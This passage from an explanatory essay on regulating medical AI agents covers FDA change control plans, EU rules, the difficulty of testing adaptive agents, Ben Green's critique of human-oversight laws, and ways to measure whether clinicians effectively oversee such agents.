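The law also depends on what the maker intends the software to do. A company that sells a general-purpose language model and makes no medical claims for it may stay outside device regulation, even if doctors use the model to diagnose patients. A hospital that connects such a model to its records may be the only organisation to have tested it for diagnosis.

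### Approving changes in advance

A company that changes an authorised device usually needs a new FDA submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to the intended use. This can be slow for AI software, which developers may want to retrain several times a year. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

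- A description of the modifications. The developer lists the specific changes it intends to make, and whether it will make them automatically or by hand, and for all users or only some.
- A modification protocol. This covers the data the developer will use, how it will retrain the model, the tests a new version must pass, and how the update will reach users.
- An impact assessment. The developer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

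Suppose one part of an agent estimates the chance of a clot in the lung, and the developer wants to retrain it every three months. The developer's protocol might require a test on 2,000 past cases that the model has never seen. The new version would have to detect at least as many clots as the old one, both overall and among groups such as older patients, without ordering many more scans. If it passes, the developer records the results and releases it without going back to the FDA. The plan does not authorize the developer to release a version that fails.

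The developer would normally need a new submission to make a significant change outside the plan, depart from the agreed tests, or rewrite the plan. Letting an agent that advises doctors start advising patients directly would almost certainly require a new submission, because the agent's intended use would change. UpDoc's plan, by contrast, lets the company raise the maximum insulin dose a clinician can set, which does not change the software's purpose.

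The EU takes a similar approach. Changes that a manufacturer planned in advance and inspectors assessed before the product's first certification do not require a new assessment, according to RAPS's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products*. The law firm King & Spalding says the Commission still has to write guidelines on which other changes count as substantial.

These plans work best when the developer controls every change. Many agents run on another company's language model, and a newer model is not always better for the job, so the developer needs either a fixed version or a contract that gives it time to test a new one. An agent that applies what it learns from one patient to the next is harder to cover, because its plan would have to describe what the agent may learn and how often somebody will test it.

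A plan for updates would also not have stopped the manager who halved the penalty for a missed clot, because he used a setting the product already offered. To prevent that, a regulator would have to examine the full range of settings when it first authorised the agent.

### Why adaptation within a case is harder to regulate

When an agent adapts within a case, the approved software stays the same, so the developer has no change to report and the regulator has no new version to compare with the old one. The regulator has to judge in advance how the agent will behave in sequences of steps nobody has seen it take.

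The number of possible paths grows quickly with each step. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 8 steps has 100 million possible sequences. Most would make no clinical sense and a good agent would never follow them, so developers can still estimate its average accuracy from a sample of patients. Rare failures are harder to detect. If one patient in 2,000 gives a combination of answers that sends the agent down a dangerous path, the developer would need to test about 6,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

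Regulators can reduce the problem by limiting what an agent may do, for example to fixed options like Decision2Care's or a fixed calculation like UpDoc's. Such limits make testing easier, but they also exclude some of the unusual questions that make an adaptive agent useful. Nobody tests doctors exhaustively either. They qualify through examinations followed by years of supervised practice. A regulator could release an agent in stages in much the same way, but the comparison does not hold if the agent starts work in a hundred hospitals on the same day.

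### Ben Green's criticism of oversight laws

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green doubts that laws like Article 14 can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on algorithms in public decisions. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others demanded "meaningful" human input. Green found that all three approaches assume people can do what the policies ask, which the research does not support. People often miss an algorithm's errors and override it when it is right.

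He then argues that these policies can do harm. An agency that would struggle to defend a flawed algorithm can adopt it by promising that a person will have the final say. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and the developer can blame the official when something goes wrong. In medicine, a hospital might similarly buy an agent it would not trust to work alone because a physician will sign the results.

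Green's evidence comes mainly from areas such as criminal justice, and g-AMIE's overseers made some useful corrections, so it would be too strong to claim that clinicians cannot oversee AI. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similarly strong claim that there is no evidence that oversight works. But Green's criticism, like Bainbridge's, applies best to an overseer who has only the agent's file. The laws do not distinguish that overseer from one who can talk to the patient.

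One defence of Article 14 is that it requires people to be able to oversee a system *effectively*, so a token signature would not comply. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) suggests that "effective" should mean the overseer has enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and the right intentions for the role. A regulator could use these conditions to reject the arrangement in the missed clot case, since the physician lacked access to the relevant facts. But meeting all four conditions does not show how well an overseer will perform.

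#### Requiring evidence that oversight works

Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve that case before the agency goes ahead. He does not propose removing people and leaving algorithms to decide. A device regulator could set similar requirements for the developer of a diagnostic agent.

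The evidence need not be very expensive to collect. A developer could plant errors, including files that lack a crucial question or test, and measure how often clinicians correct them. If clinicians corrected 60 of 100 dangerous errors, the true correction rate would probably lie between about 50% and 70%, though the range would be wider if only a few clinicians took part. Hospitals would need to repeat the exercise during normal work.

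#### Regulating the person and the system together

A regulator could also judge the clinician and the agent as a team. The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), adopted this idea in their 2021 joint principles for machine learning in medical devices, which emphasise the performance of the human-AI team over that of the model alone. Judging the team would avoid arguments about whether a signature counts as oversight, because the developer would have to show what difference the signature makes.

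A team can be accurate even if its overseer contributes nothing, because she may not read the files, or her mistakes may cancel out her corrections. The regulator would need separate results for the agent, the clinicians, and the two together, with a count of the serious errors in each. It would also need to test the team under the workload that hospitals plan, since a physician who passes with twenty minutes per case might fail with three.

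Britain has an opportunity to write such a requirement. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, which it planned to publish in 2026. The joint principles are voluntary, so a developer can endorse them and still test its agent without clinicians.
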